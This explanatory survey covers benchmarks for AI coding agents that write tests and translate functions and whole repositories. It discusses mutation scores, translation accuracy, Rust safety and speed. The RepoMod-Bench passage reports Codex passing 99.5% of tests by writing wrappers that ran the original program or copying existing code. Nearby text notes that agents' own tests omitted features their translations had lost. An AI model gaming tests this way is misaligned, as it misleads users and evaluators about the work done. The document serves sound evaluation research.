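Claude Opus 5's score on TestSuiteBench is about 17 times XRepoTest's average of 3.2%, but the two figures are not comparable. XRepoTest's average comes from single answers given with little context, some by very small models, while the agents in TestSuiteBench could run and revise their tests for up to six hours. The treatment of failing tests matters just as much. If one test in a suite of 500 is wrong, TestSuiteBench drops that test, while XRepoTest gives the whole suite a zero. At Claude Opus 5's rate of valid tests, a suite of that size would contain about 20 failing ones, so it would probably score zero on XRepoTest. XRepoTest's mutants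 are also small mechanical changes to one function, while TestSuiteBench's break requirements across a whole application.

### Can agents verify what they build?

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. Their main evidence is the gap between the reference-test pass rates in the table's last column and the mutation scores. Claude Opus 5's programs pass 91.8% of the reference tests, but its test suites miss almost half of the mutants.

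A gap of this kind would exist even for a good tester, because one general rule in a program can handle many cases that each need their own test. For example, the specification of ast-grep, a code search tool, requires its `run` command to accept several files. A program that loops over every file it receives will pass the reference test for two files, even if its author never thought about that case. One mutant ignores the second file, and a suite catches it only by including a test with two files. Claude Opus 5 wrote such a test, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested `run` with a single file.

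The mutants are also unusually hard to catch. Egashira and colleagues revised them so that as few reference tests as possible would detect them, which raised the share caught by exactly one test from 32% to 73%. They acknowledge that such mutants may depend on very particular inputs and may not resemble real faults. The reference suites catch every mutant because the mutants were built around their tests. A second suite of equal quality would probably miss some, but the experiment had no human testers write one, so the number is unknown.

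The agents' programs were not fully correct either. A program that fails 8.2% of the reference tests fails about 56 tests in a suite of the median size. If an agent's own mistakes resembled the mutants, Claude Opus 5's tests would detect only about half of them. That is a good reason not to let an agent approve its own work using its own tests, even if the comparison exaggerates the difference between building and testing. Running each agent's suite on its own program and counting the faults found would be a more direct experiment.

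The suites are weak partly because the agents did too little work. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites had about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites. Its mutation score rose from 31.3% at low reasoning effort to 46.5% at very high effort, while the cost rose from $0.45 to $2.40 per application. But Claude Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer tests than the reference suites contain and still missed 44.5% of the mutants, so writing more tests isn't enough.

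Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the working reference program along with the specification barely raised its mutation score, from 37.7% to 38.1%, although the share of its tests that passed on the original rose from 94.4% to 98.4%. In Chu and colleagues' terms, the program improves the oracle, because the agent can run it on any input and see the right output, but the agent still has to choose which inputs to try. If it never gives `run` two files, it doesn't benefit from the program handling them correctly. Egashira and colleagues tried this with only one model, so an agent that used the program to explore more unusual cases might benefit more.

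Weak assertions also let some mutants through. One mutant produced a setup script for the wrong command shell, Zsh instead of Elvish. Claude Opus 5's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, which was also true of the Zsh script.

Different models mostly miss the same mutants. Claude Opus 5's test suites alone caught 54% of the mutants, and adding the suites from GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised that to 59%.

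Scores could be even lower in ordinary projects, where specifications are rarely this detailed. When Egashira and colleagues replaced their own specification with the official documentation for 30 extensively documented applications, GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. It wrote 40% fewer tests, and fewer of them were valid. The comparison is harsh, because many mutants break behaviour that the official documentation may never mention, and an agent without the code can't learn about it any other way.

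## Translating functions and short programs

A translation benchmark uses the original program's behaviour as the correct answer, but its builder still has to choose which inputs to run and how to compare the results.

### When a translation is correct

A correct translation gives the same outputs and has the same effects as the original for the same inputs, within an agreed range. Effects include printing text, writing a file and changing a list that the caller passed in. The range matters because languages differ even in basic arithmetic. This Python function averages two whole numbers and rounds down:

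```python
def average(a, b):
    return (a + b) // 2
```

The obvious Java version looks almost the same:

```java
static int average(int a, int b) {
    return (a + b) / 2;
}
```

| a | b | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| −3 | −4 | −4 | −3 |
| 2,000,000,000 | 2,000,000,000 | 2,000,000,000 | −147,483,648 |

In the third row, both programs divide −7 by 2. Python's `//` rounds −3.5 down to −4, while Java's `/` drops the fraction and gives −3. This wrong translation would pass a test suite that uses only positive numbers. In *Lost in Translation*, Pan, Sankar and colleagues (2023) give a real example in which a model replaced `//` with `/`. They recommend calling `Math.floor` after the division, but that works only if the division keeps the fraction, which Java's `/` doesn't do for integers.

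This mistake is easy to overlook. Lachaux and colleagues present `(a + b) // 2` as an accurate Python translation of `(a + b) / 2` in C++. C++, like Java, drops the fraction, while Python rounds down. If the inputs are −3 and −4, the C++ version returns −3 and the Python version returns −4. Rabbi, Saha and Yang (2026) point out in *Beyond Translation Accuracy* that remainders and rounding cause similar problems. For example, `-7 % 2` is 1 in Python and −1 in Java.

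The last row of the table shows an integer overflow. A Java `int` can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so the sum of 4 billion wraps around to a negative number, which the program then halves. Python's integers have no fixed limit. This difference doesn't matter in a program that averages exam marks, but it could cause serious errors in one that handles large sums of money.

Benchmark builders handle such cases differently, so the same translation could pass under one policy and fail under another. *TREAT* (2025) ran its tests on known Java solutions and removed those that caused overflow or type problems. In *BabelCoder*, Rabbi, Saha and colleagues (2025) converted Python tests to Java with a program that picked a wider number type when a value would overflow. Pan and colleagues kept a test with a large number that Java's 32-bit `Float` could not handle, and counted the failure as a translation bug.

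A grader that compares only return values can't check translations of functions that print their result or change their input and return nothing. The *BabelCoder* researchers found 33 such functions in a set of 464 Python functions derived from Lachaux and colleagues' test set, and added return statements to them by hand. They suspect that a rival system's published score of 81.33% is too high because its evaluation overlooked the problem.

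### From comparing text to running code

Early studies compared a translation with a human-written reference, using either exact match or BLEU, the text-overlap score that was also a poor measure of program correctness in the HumanEval study. In 2020, Lachaux and colleagues compared the programs' outputs instead. Their measure, computational accuracy, is the share of functions that give the right output on every test input. They applied all three measures to TransCoder, a model that learned to translate without paired examples of the same program in two languages.

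| Direction | Exact match | BLEU (out of 100) | Computational accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C++ | 24.7% | 97.0 | 80.9% |
| C++ to Java | 3.1% | 85.4 | 60.9% |
| C++ to Python | 6.7% | 70.1 | 44.5% |
| Java to Python | 3.7% | 68.1 | 35.0% |
| Python to C++ | 4.9% | 65.4 | 32.2% |
| Python to Java | 0.8% | 64.6 | 24.7% |

Exact matching would reject almost all of the working translations from C++ to Java. BLEU can overstate quality. The score of 64.6 for Python to Java sounds respectable, but three-quarters of the translations fail. Lachaux and colleagues write that BLEU doesn't correlate well with computational accuracy. But BLEU ranks the six translation directions in the same order as computational accuracy does, so it carries some information about a single model.

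BLEU-style scores are more misleading when used to compare different systems. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used CodeBLEU, which adds comparisons of program structure and data flow to the text overlap. Two small models trained for translation, StructCoder and VIM-PT, had CodeBLEU scores close to those of UniTrans, a system built on GPT-3.5. But on one benchmark, only 19.3% of StructCoder's translations and 34.3% of VIM-PT's passed the tests, compared with 94.4% of UniTrans's.

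Computational accuracy depends on the inputs used to test each function. Lachaux and colleagues generated 10 random inputs per function, using the parameter types in the Java version. Random letters would have been useless for some functions. For example, a function that checks whether a number written as text is divisible by 13 could return "false" for every string of letters. They therefore alternated between letters, digits, and strings of 0s and 1s. They drew the numbers in integer arrays from 0 to 100, from −100 to 100, or from just 0 and 1. Negative numbers can expose a division error, but numbers in these ranges are too small for the sum of a short array to overflow.

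TransCoder's most widely quoted results also depend on repeated attempts. Its developers announced that it correctly translated more than 90% of Java functions to C++, but they counted a function as correct if any of 25 candidate translations passed. With one candidate, the result was 80.9%. From C++ to Java, TransCoder scored 74.8% with 25 candidates and 60.9% with one, compared with 61.0% for a commercial tool. When the model generated 10 candidates and submitted the one it rated most probable, it scored 65.1%.

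*The test set for the TransCoder system* (Davis, 2020) examined the functions. They averaged about 11 lines, none defined a class, and Davis found none that called another user-written function. Of the first 100 Java examples, 45 used only features that a beginner would learn in about a month. Java and C++ are nearly identical in these features, which probably explains the high scores for translating Java to C++. Davis concluded that nobody knew how well TransCoder would handle the parts of the languages that differ most.

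### Exercises solved in several languages

A translation benchmark needs programs with known behaviour, and ideally a solution to the same problem in each language. Programming exercises are a convenient source because people have already solved them in many languages.

| Collection | Material | Languages | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder test set | 852 functions from a tutorial site | C++, Java, Python | 10 inputs each for 463 to 481 functions per language |
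| CodeNet | 14 million programs from online contests | 55 | One per program in a widely reused subset of 1,000 |
| AVATAR | 9,515 contest solutions | Java, Python | About 20 per program, for 250 problems |
| PolyHumanEval | The 164 HumanEval problems | 14 | Generated from one shared description per problem |
| G-TransEval | 400 problems with difficulty labels | C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, Python | A suite for every language pair |

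CodeTransOcean is a similar benchmark. *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as large and covering many language pairs.

The programs in CodeNet and AVATAR read text and print text, so the same test works in any language. Functions are harder to test because the test itself has to call them in the new language. *Unraveling the Potential of Large Language Models in Code Translation* (2024) introduces PolyHumanEval, which describes each problem's inputs, outputs and data types once in a language-neutral form. A program then generates equivalent tests in all 14 languages. *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (2026) uses rule-based conversion to extend HumanEval to 25 target languages.

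*BabelCoder* graded the same translations with the official tests and with new, model-generated tests. On CodeNet, which has only one official test per program, more translations passed the official test than the generated tests in all 20 language pairs, by up to 10.5 percentage points. On AVATAR, which has about 20 official tests per program, fewer translations passed the official tests in all eight pairs. This reversal suggests that a single test misses errors, but the CodeNet gap doesn't measure how many incorrect translations were accepted, because some generated inputs may break the rules of the exercise.

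Some of the exercises contain mistakes too. *BabelCoder* dropped 10 of AVATAR's 250 Java programs and 11 of its 250 Python programs because the known solutions failed their own tests.

### Seven models in 2023

Pan and colleagues carried out the first large study of how language models fail at translation. They took 1,700 pieces of code in C, C++, Go, Java and Python from CodeNet, AVATAR, EvalPlus (an improved version of HumanEval) and two real projects. Each of seven models attempted 6,197 translations, with one prompt per translation. A translation succeeded if it compiled, ran and passed the tests.

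The success rates ranged from 2.1% to 47.3%, and GPT-4 had the highest. Its 47.3% is the unweighted average of five scores: 82.0% on CodeNet, 61.5% on AVATAR, 79.3% on EvalPlus, and 13.6% and 0% on the two projects. The projects account for two-fifths of the average but supplied only 37 of the 6,197 translations. GPT-4 failed on 1,558 of all the translations, so about 75% succeeded.

Eight people spent about 630 hours sorting the bugs in GPT-4's failed translations into 15 categories, which form five groups.

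| Group | Share of 1,748 bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data types, input and output | 33.5% | Reading two numbers from a line that contains three |
| Differences between languages | 30.5% | Leaving an unused import in Go, which Go forbids |
| Logic and dependencies | 24.2% | Forgetting to import a library |
| Limits of the model | 6.6% | Writing an explanation in the middle of the code |
| Other | 5.1% | Running out of memory during the test |

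The most common type of error, at 24.3%, was breaking a rule of the target language. A compiler catches these errors immediately, so a model that can compile its code and try again should avoid most of them. Incorrect use of operators, such as `/` instead of `//`, accounted for only 0.6%. That figure probably understates the problem, because Pan and colleagues studied only failed translations, and a translation with a division error that no test exposed would have counted as a success.

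Misread input was the second most common category, at 18.1%, but its frequency depended heavily on the benchmark. Nearly all of these bugs occurred in CodeNet and AVATAR, whose programs have to read their input from text. EvalPlus, which calls functions directly, had only one. Another 3.9% of the bugs were in the format of the output. In one case, the Java program printed "H" followed directly by a number, while the Python translation calculated the number correctly but put a space before it. That space could be a serious error if another program reads the output, but it is little evidence of whether the model understood the algorithm.

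### Prompts, compilers and time limits

How an evaluator extracts code from a model's answer can affect measured accuracy more than the choice of model does. *Output Format Biases in the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) tested 11 models on 3,820 translation tasks. The models often surrounded their code with explanations or quotation marks, which a compiler treats as errors. Combining a more precise prompt with a program that extracted the code raised average computational accuracy from 4.92% to 31.92%.

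Newer models cause less of this trouble. In *Beyond Translation Accuracy*, Rabbi and colleagues found stray text in fewer than 1% of answers from GPT-4o when the prompt asked for code alone. About 600 of GPT-4o's 6,164 translations failed at first, and they inspected 150 of those failures by hand. They looked for cases where the unchanged code would pass once they corrected the test set-up, and found several causes:

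- The compile command left out an instruction to include a library, such as the one for mathematical functions in C.
- A Python translation had to meet a time limit meant for a much faster C++ program.
- The tests themselves contained mistakes from their conversion to Java, which affected roughly 5% to 10% of the EvalPlus cases.

Rabbi and colleagues also found translations that had the right logic but never called their main function, so they printed nothing. A simple check can repair these, but a user would still have to add the missing call. Rabbi and colleagues don't report how many of the 150 failures were wrong rejections, so nobody can use their results to correct a published score.

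The prompt may also reveal part of the answer. CodeGeeX, a model trained partly for translation, scored 25.6% on one benchmark when its prompt included the translation's imports, class declaration and function signature (the function's name and the types of its inputs and result). When Pan and colleagues removed these details, the score fell to 0.02%. They considered the original prompt unrealistic because a person would have to write those lines for every translation. In an actual migration, however, someone has to decide on the signature because other code will call the function.

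### What the newer results leave to solve

Fan and colleagues tested 11 systems on G-TransEval, TransCoder-Uni (a cleaned version of the TransCoder test set) and ClassEval-T (94 whole classes). The table shows computational accuracy averaged over language pairs.

| System | G-TransEval | TransCoder-Uni | ClassEval-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniTrans, built on GPT-3.5 | 94.4% | 91.7% | 24.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.2% | 90.1% | 18.8% |
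| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92.9% | 89.8% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| TransCoder-ST, a successor to TransCoder | 57.0% | 68.8% | not run |

The two sets of single functions no longer separate strong models from weak ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash can resolve more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified, yet it does no better on these two sets than GPT-3.5, a model from 2023. Contamination could have raised all of these scores, but the three general models also scored 90% to 96% on a separate set that Fan and colleagues used to check for contamination.

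Many of the remaining failures concern function signatures. In one task, a model translated into C# a JavaScript function that joins two long numbers stored as lists of digits. The tests expected the type `List<int>`, but the model chose `int[]`, which also stores a list of whole numbers. JavaScript doesn't declare types, so nothing in the source favored either one. The tests were too strict, as they sometimes are in repair benchmarks. Signature mismatches made up about 35% of the failures that Fan and colleagues sampled on G-TransEval.

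Types help explain why the direction of translation matters so much. On G-TransEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 99.3% from C++ to Python but 76.3% from Python to C++, where it had to supply types that the source left out. On TransCoder-Uni, whose functions mostly use simple types, the scores were closer, at 89.3% and 82.7% respectively.

Contest programs avoid the signature problem, and they also leave little room for improvement. BabelCoder, which runs GPT-4o in a scaffold, averaged 94.18% across four benchmarks, including CodeNet and AVATAR. Without access to the official tests, it has the model generate test inputs, runs the original program to get the correct outputs, and repairs the translation when its outputs differ. Anyone translating a working program could do the same, but a developer fixing a new bug has no correct program to compare against.

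None of these studies includes a leading model from late 2026. Such a model could gain only a few points on these sets, and some of those points would depend on guessing a type or matching a faulty test.

Whole classes look much harder to translate, since even UniTrans translated only about a quarter of them correctly. Fan and colleagues attribute this mainly to how hard it is to preserve behaviour across many connected functions, noting that 89.4% of UniTrans's classes compiled. But in their sample of 150 failed classes, 53.3% had mismatched signatures and only 19.3% had logic errors. A class can compile even if its signatures don't match the calls in the tests. Some of these mismatches are real mistakes, particularly when the source code declares its types, but others may be reasonable choices that fail the tests.

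Testing a complete program only through its commands or web interface removes that ambiguity. In *RepoMod-Bench*, Li, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested whole repositories this way and found that average pass rates fell from 91.3% on projects under 10,000 lines to 15.3% on those over 50,000.

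## Translating whole repositories

A project can fail to work even if every function in it is translated correctly. The new version also needs build files, suitable libraries, and names and types that agree across files. The old tests call functions in the original language, so they can't run on the translation, and benchmark builders have to grade it another way.

### What a whole project adds

Build files specify which files and libraries the compiler should combine. For example, a Java project that uses the build tool Maven lists its libraries in `pom.xml`. A model that translates a Python project into Java has to write this file from scratch, and a mistake in it can stop otherwise correct code from compiling.

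Davis and Khillan (2025), in *PAREVAL-REPO*, separated this problem from the translation of the code itself. In their benchmark, models translate six scientific and AI programs, of 109 to 3,039 lines, between systems for programming graphics processors (GPUs). Most of the 16 tasks go from CUDA, NVIDIA's system, to OpenMP or Kokkos, which also support other hardware. They compiled the translations once with the model's build file and once with one they wrote by hand. Success rates were consistently much lower with the model's file.

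Dependencies between files caused many of the other failures. When a program spanned multiple files, the compiler often reported undeclared names, or calls whose arguments didn't match the function's definition. A model that renames a function in one file has to use the new name in every file that calls it.

Some libraries have no counterpart in the new language. *RepoTransBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) excludes Python projects that use packages such as PyTorch or matplotlib, because it would be unreasonable to expect a model to rebuild them in Java. This makes the tasks feasible but removes a common difficulty of real migrations. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li and colleagues) keeps some of these cases. The website generator hugo relies on Go's template language, which no Rust library fully supports, and the best translation passed 46% of the tests. Another project, gitleaks, uses text patterns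 to search code for leaked passwords, and Go and Rust accept slightly different patterns. Two agents running GPT-5.2 passed less than 6% of its tests, while two running Claude Opus 4.5 passed more than 91%, so a capable agent can sometimes work around such a difference.

### Where the tests come from

Builders have three main ways to test a program in its new language.

| Approach | What it makes easier | What it can hide |
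|---|---|---|
| Translate the old tests | Grading any project that has tests, including libraries | Mistakes in the translated tests, and features they leave out |
| Fix the new program's interfaces and supply tests for them | Accepting correct code that would otherwise fail over a name or type | Whether the model could have designed good interfaces |
| Test both programs from outside | Using identical tests for the old and new versions | How the new program works inside, and whether it is a translation at all |

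RepoTransBench uses translated tests. It asks models to translate 100 Python projects, averaging 352 lines each, into Java. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o translate each project and its tests, and then three people corrected the tests. These reviewers used compilation as their main check. After their corrections, 83% of the projects compiled, and they agreed that the tests were not at fault in the other 17%. But a test with a wrong expected value can still compile. Builders of repair benchmarks can check for such errors by running the tests on the reference patch, but translation benchmarks often have no finished translation to run them on.

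Translated tests are especially unreliable when the same system writes both the tests and the program. In *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust*, Le-Anh, Le and colleagues (2026) found that such systems tend to leave out tests for features that their own translations have lost. They compared Claude Code with their own system, RustPrint, on eight C projects. Another agent adapted each system's tests to the other's programs. Claude Code's translations passed 93.5% of its own tests on average but only 66.2% of RustPrint's. RustPrint's translations, made with GPT-5.4, passed 98.0% of its own tests and 99.4% of Claude Code's. Faulty adaptation probably explains little of Claude Code's drop, since almost all the tests adapted in the other direction passed.

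For *CRUST-Bench*, Khatry, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 100 C projects, averaging 958 lines, and wrote a Rust interface for each, consisting of data types and function signatures with empty bodies. They also adapted the C tests to call the Rust functions. This took about an hour and a half per project. To check that the interfaces were workable, they completed 20 of the projects themselves and passed all the tests. A model receives the C code, the interface and the tests. It succeeds if it implements every function, the project compiles and all the tests pass.

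This design prevents many of the signature mismatches that Fan and colleagues found when models translated whole classes. It also spares the model some of the hardest work. In one project, the C code refers to a key by its raw memory address, while the Rust interface uses `Vec<u8>`, a list of bytes whose memory Rust manages. Someone migrating real C code would have to make such decisions throughout.

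*Skeleton-Guided-Translation* (2025) takes a similar approach to translating 13 projects from Java to C#. The model fills in a skeleton that already compiles and has the original file structure.

*RustRepoTrans* (2024) reduces the task further, giving the model the context of a real repository but keeping the amount to translate manageable. It argues that a score for a whole repository makes it hard to tell what went wrong, partly because libraries differ between languages. Guan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RepoTransAgent*, also worked on single functions inside repositories, using hundreds of matched Java and C# functions from six projects. Given the target signature, their system produced translations that compiled in 55.3% of cases and passed the tests in 45.8%. The gap is fairly small, probably because the rest of the project already works.

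The 21 projects in RepoMod-Bench are command-line tools and web services, so its tests can run a command or send a network request and check the response. Li and colleagues converted each project's own tests to this form, dropped those that depended on the program's internals, and confirmed that the original program passed the rest. The suite has 11,616 tests for 1.6 million lines of code, and the projects involve eight languages. Agents don't see the tests and may organise the new code however they like. The method can't grade libraries that other code has to call directly, or programs with a graphical interface.

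Passing the tests also doesn't show that the new program does the work itself. In an early trial on ten projects, Codex passed 99.5% of the tests, but for five projects it had written a wrapper, a small program that runs the original. For two others it used an outside library or copied an existing project. Only three were real translations, compared with nine of Claude Code's ten. Li and colleagues then added explicit rules against these shortcuts and report that the agents stopped using them. Deleting the original program before grading would be a further check, because wrappers would stop working.

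### Compiling and passing every test

A translated program can compile and still do almost nothing correctly, so the table compares the share of translations that compiled with the share that passed every test. The last row combines the 84 runs by the four agents on RepoMod-Bench.

| Benchmark and system | Compiled | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| RepoTransBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt | 28.3% | 7.3% |
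| CRUST-Bench, OpenAI o1, one attempt | 32% | 15% |
| CRUST-Bench, o1, three repairs using compiler errors | 69% | 28% |
| CRUST-Bench, o1, three repairs using compiler errors and failed tests | 54% | 37% |
| RepoMod-Bench, four agents | 98.8% | 17.9% |

The RepoTransBench result is from 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest. Even then, five rounds of debugging with feedback raised the share of projects for which GPT-4o passed every test from 4% to 21%.

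On CRUST-Bench, compiler errors helped o1 produce many more programs that compiled, but fewer than half of those passed the tests. Showing o1 the failed tests as well led to more programs that passed but fewer that compiled. Khatry and colleagues attribute this to the model making bolder changes, which sometimes introduced new compiler errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern.

Models often broke Rust's borrowing rules, which limit when one part of a program may change data that another part is using. Such errors appeared in 42% of o1's first attempts. C has no equivalent rules, so the C source doesn't show which parts of the program may change a value. Some models also reached their output limit and left functions unfinished.

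The agents on RepoMod-Bench could run the compiler as they worked, and 83 of their 84 translations compiled, but only 15 passed every test. The figures aren't directly comparable with RepoTransBench's. RepoMod-Bench compiles the program alone, while RepoTransBench compiles it together with its Java tests, so a function with the wrong name can make the build fail.

Li and colleagues usually report the average share of tests passed, which is much higher than the share of projects that pass every test. Claude Code had the highest average, at 48.2%, but it passed every test on only four of the 21 projects. The average includes partial successes, though a translation that passes half the tests couldn't replace the original.

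The scaffold mattered about as much as the model. With GPT-5.2, OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, averaged 43.0%, while Codex averaged 30.4%. With Claude Opus 4.5, OpenCode's average of 42.0% was lower than Claude Code's. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

*Translator vs. Challenger* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes TRAIL, a system that learns translation rules from earlier failures. One agent proposes a rule, such as how to handle the zero byte that ends a text string in C. Another writes small programs designed to break the rule, and a third revises it when a translation fails. On CRUST-Bench, averaged over three models, TRAIL improved compilation by 23.1% and test success by 15.9% over the best competing method that uses language models. These are relative gains, so a 15.9% improvement would raise a score of 40% to about 46%.

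### How scores fall with size

The table breaks down the fall in RepoMod-Bench scores by the size of the original project.

| Lines in the original project | Projects | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 3 | 91.3% |
| 10,000 to under 50,000 | 6 | 66.9% |
| 50,000 or more | 12 | 15.3% |

The three small projects have 14 lines, 762 lines and about 2,500 lines, which is very little for this purpose. No agent passed every test on a project of more than 20,000 lines. The best result on the largest project, a 211,000-line calculator called qalculate, was 19.5%.

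Large programs are also harder to translate because they often need specialised knowledge. For example, qalculate contains an engine for symbolic mathematics. By contrast, all four agents passed at least 98% of the tests for toml and jmespath, which have about 14,000 and 19,000 lines. Some projects already have public versions in the target language, and remembering these may have helped the agents. Memory isn't enough by itself, though, since jq, a tool for processing structured data, already has a Go version and the best agent passed only 50.9% of its tests.

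A single bug can also make an otherwise good translation fail most of its tests. OpenCode with Claude translated tokei, a tool that counts lines of code, but the translated program miscounted lines by one and passed 3.6% of the tests. Its translation of charcoal-cli had a syntax error that stopped the program from starting, and passed 0.5%. OpenCode with GPT-5.2 passed more than 99% on both projects. The average for medium-sized projects therefore depends partly on a few small mistakes.

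On large projects, the agents often left most of the program untranslated. Codex wrote 1,059 lines for hugo, whose source has 122,000. For taskwarrior, a to-do list manager, the agents typically implemented 10 to 12 of more than 52 commands. The agents had time to do more, since their average run took between 16 and 39 minutes and the limit was four hours.

In a separate trial on ten projects, Li and colleagues asked Claude Code to continue the same work, starting it five times in all. Its average score rose from 66.6% to 77.6%, but most of the gain came from tokei, where fixing one bug raised its score from 7.6% to 96.4%. The other nine projects gained 2.4 points on average, and taskwarrior rose only from 19.9% to 21.1%.

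The limit was much lower on ParEval-Repo, where no combination of model and method produced a working translation of a program longer than 133 lines. Davis and Khillan used mostly small or compressed models to save money, so this result is weak evidence about today's leading models. They included one program with public translations, XSBench, to test whether memorized translations would help. No model translated its 2,449 lines correctly, so they could not detect any such advantage.

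### Why passing tests is not enough for Rust

People usually move C programs to Rust to make them safer. C lets a program read past the end of an array or use memory it has already released, and attackers can exploit such mistakes. Rust prevents them with compile-time rules and runtime checks. But Rust also has an `unsafe` mode, in which the programmer can use raw memory addresses and is responsible for using them correctly. A translation that stays in this mode does not make the program safer.

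Take a C function that returns the last number in an array:

```c
int last(int *a, int n) {
    return a[n - 1];
}
```

A mechanical translation keeps the address and the separate length:

```rust
unsafe fn last(a: *mut i32, n: i32) -> i32 {
    *a.offset((n - 1) as isize)
}
```

A translation that uses Rust's own features looks different:

```rust
fn last(a: &[i32]) -> Option<i32> {
    a.last().copied()
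}
```

For the numbers 3, 5 and 8, all three versions find 8. For an empty array, the first two try to read the memory just before it, while the third returns `None`, Rust's value for a missing result. Tests that use only non-empty arrays miss this difference. The safe version also has a different signature, so a benchmark that required the old one would discourage the better design.

C2Rust is a widely used tool that translates C to Rust by fixed rules, without a language model. It preserves behaviour well but produces mostly unsafe code. In *SpeC2Rust*, Yao, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that between 51% and 92% of the lines were unsafe in C2Rust's translations of eight projects. They also counted declarations of raw pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) and reads and writes through them. On the largest project, C2Rust's output declared 6,168 raw pointers.

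Le-Anh and colleagues instead measured the share of public functions that other code can call without `unsafe`, and the share of files with no unsafe blocks. Claude Code scored 99.1% on the first measure and 91.1% on the second. The first can miss unsafe code inside a function that looks safe to its callers. The second treats a file with one unsafe line the same as a file full of them, so line counts are a useful addition.

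None of these safety scores shows whether the program works, so they are meaningful only alongside test results. The Self-Repair method, using GPT-5.4, scored 99.2% for functions and 97.7% for files, even though none of its eight translated projects compiled.

Researchers also try to measure whether code is idiomatic, meaning that it uses the language the way experienced programmers would. They often count warnings from Clippy, Rust's official tool for finding poor style and common mistakes. Dividing the count by the number of lines in the original C program prevents a translation from looking better just because it is long. But Clippy only detects patterns it has rules for, so its warnings don't measure whether the overall design makes sense.

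### Speed

Many C programs have to run fast, and a translation that passes every test may still be too slow. RepoTransBench, CRUST-Bench and RepoMod-Bench don't score speed. ParEval-Repo requires translated programs to run on a GPU, but not to be as fast as the originals.

In October 2026, Yuan, Wang and colleagues, in *Where Does the Performance Go?*, measured what mechanical translation costs. They translated real C projects with C2Rust and timed complete operations, such as compressing a set of files. Both versions received the same inputs and ran on the same processor, with its clock speed held steady. They used the same version of LLVM, the system that optimises both C and Rust code, for both languages. After five warm-up runs, they collected 30 pairs of timings, alternating which version ran first, and compared the medians:

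slowdown = (Rust time − C time) / C time

On the first eight projects, the Rust version was more than 3% slower than the C version for 12 of 19 operations, and more than 25% slower for eight of those 12. Speed also varied widely within a single project. In xxHash, a library that computes short fingerprints of data by several methods, one method ran almost exactly as fast as in C, another was 33.1% slower and a third was 62.2% slower. A single speed figure for the whole project would hide these differences.

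To find the causes, Yuan and colleagues split running time into three factors:

time = instructions × cycles per instruction × length of a cycle

For the slowest xxHash method, the Rust version executed 0.475 times as many instructions, but each took 3.417 times as many processor cycles on average. The product, 1.62, matches the 62% slowdown. Counting instructions alone would have suggested that the Rust version was faster.

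Some of the lost time came from unnecessary checks. In the compression program bzip2, a loop calculates a position as `i * 16 + j`, where `i` and `j` are both below 16. The result can't exceed 255, but the Rust version still checks on every access that it is within the bounds of a 256-item array. In other cases, the compiler did not apply an optimisation that it had used on the C code.

Yuan and colleagues turned nine such causes into rules for a language model to follow when rewriting slow code. Their tool, PerfR, keeps a change only if the program still gives the same output and runs faster. It sped up 40 of 41 operations in 12 other projects, and 18 became faster than the original C. However, one suggested change replaces a checked number conversion with `to_int_unchecked`, which Rust allows only in unsafe code, so recovering speed can conflict with safety. Because the study started from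 C2Rust's output, it provides little evidence about the speed of translations written in safe Rust.

### Translating through a specification

A model that translates directly from C code tends to copy the code's structure. Several recent systems therefore have the model describe what the program does and then write the new version from that description.

*Beyond Source Code* (Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 300 short C programs, averaging a little over 60 lines. GPT-5.2 translated each program from its code, from a written specification, or from both. The model had also written the specifications, having been told to describe what each program guarantees but not how it works.

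| Input | Programs that passed the tests | Unsafe blocks | Clippy style warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| C code | 296 of 300 | 82 | 1,084 |
| Specification | 286 of 300 | 14 | 456 |
| Both | 295 of 300 | 22 | 842 |

Using both inputs avoided most of the unsafe code with almost no loss of correctness. The specification alone gave the safest and most idiomatic code but produced ten fewer correct programs.

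To check each specification, Tadesse and colleagues had the model write a new C program from it and ran that program on the tests. If the program failed, the model revised the specification, up to three times. Without this step, only 259 programs passed. One specification described a cube-root calculation only as an "iterative method". The translation started from a different first guess and failed, because the printed answer depends on the starting point. The revised specification gave the starting value and the full formula, so it ended up describing the implementation. Some of the improvement may not carry over to other inputs, because the same tests were later used to grade the translations.

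SpeC2Rust applies the approach to whole repositories. It divides a C project into modules and writes requirements, a design and a list of tasks for each. A model then writes the Rust files from these documents, looking up the C code when needed, and keeps a register of names and types so that the files use them consistently. Finally, it fixes compiler errors and test failures. With GPT-5.4, it translated eight projects of about 400 to 50,000 lines into Rust with no unsafe code. All of them passed their tests, at a total cost of $63.

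The tests are a weak check, though. There are only 140 for all eight projects, including 15 for cflow, which has almost 50,000 lines. The repair stage runs these tests and continues until they pass, so a perfect score is weaker evidence of a correct translation than it would be on hidden tests. The Rust version of the `cat` command has 3,538 lines, compared with about 28,000 in the C project. The missing lines may have been unnecessary in Rust or handled situations that the four tests for `cat` don't cover.

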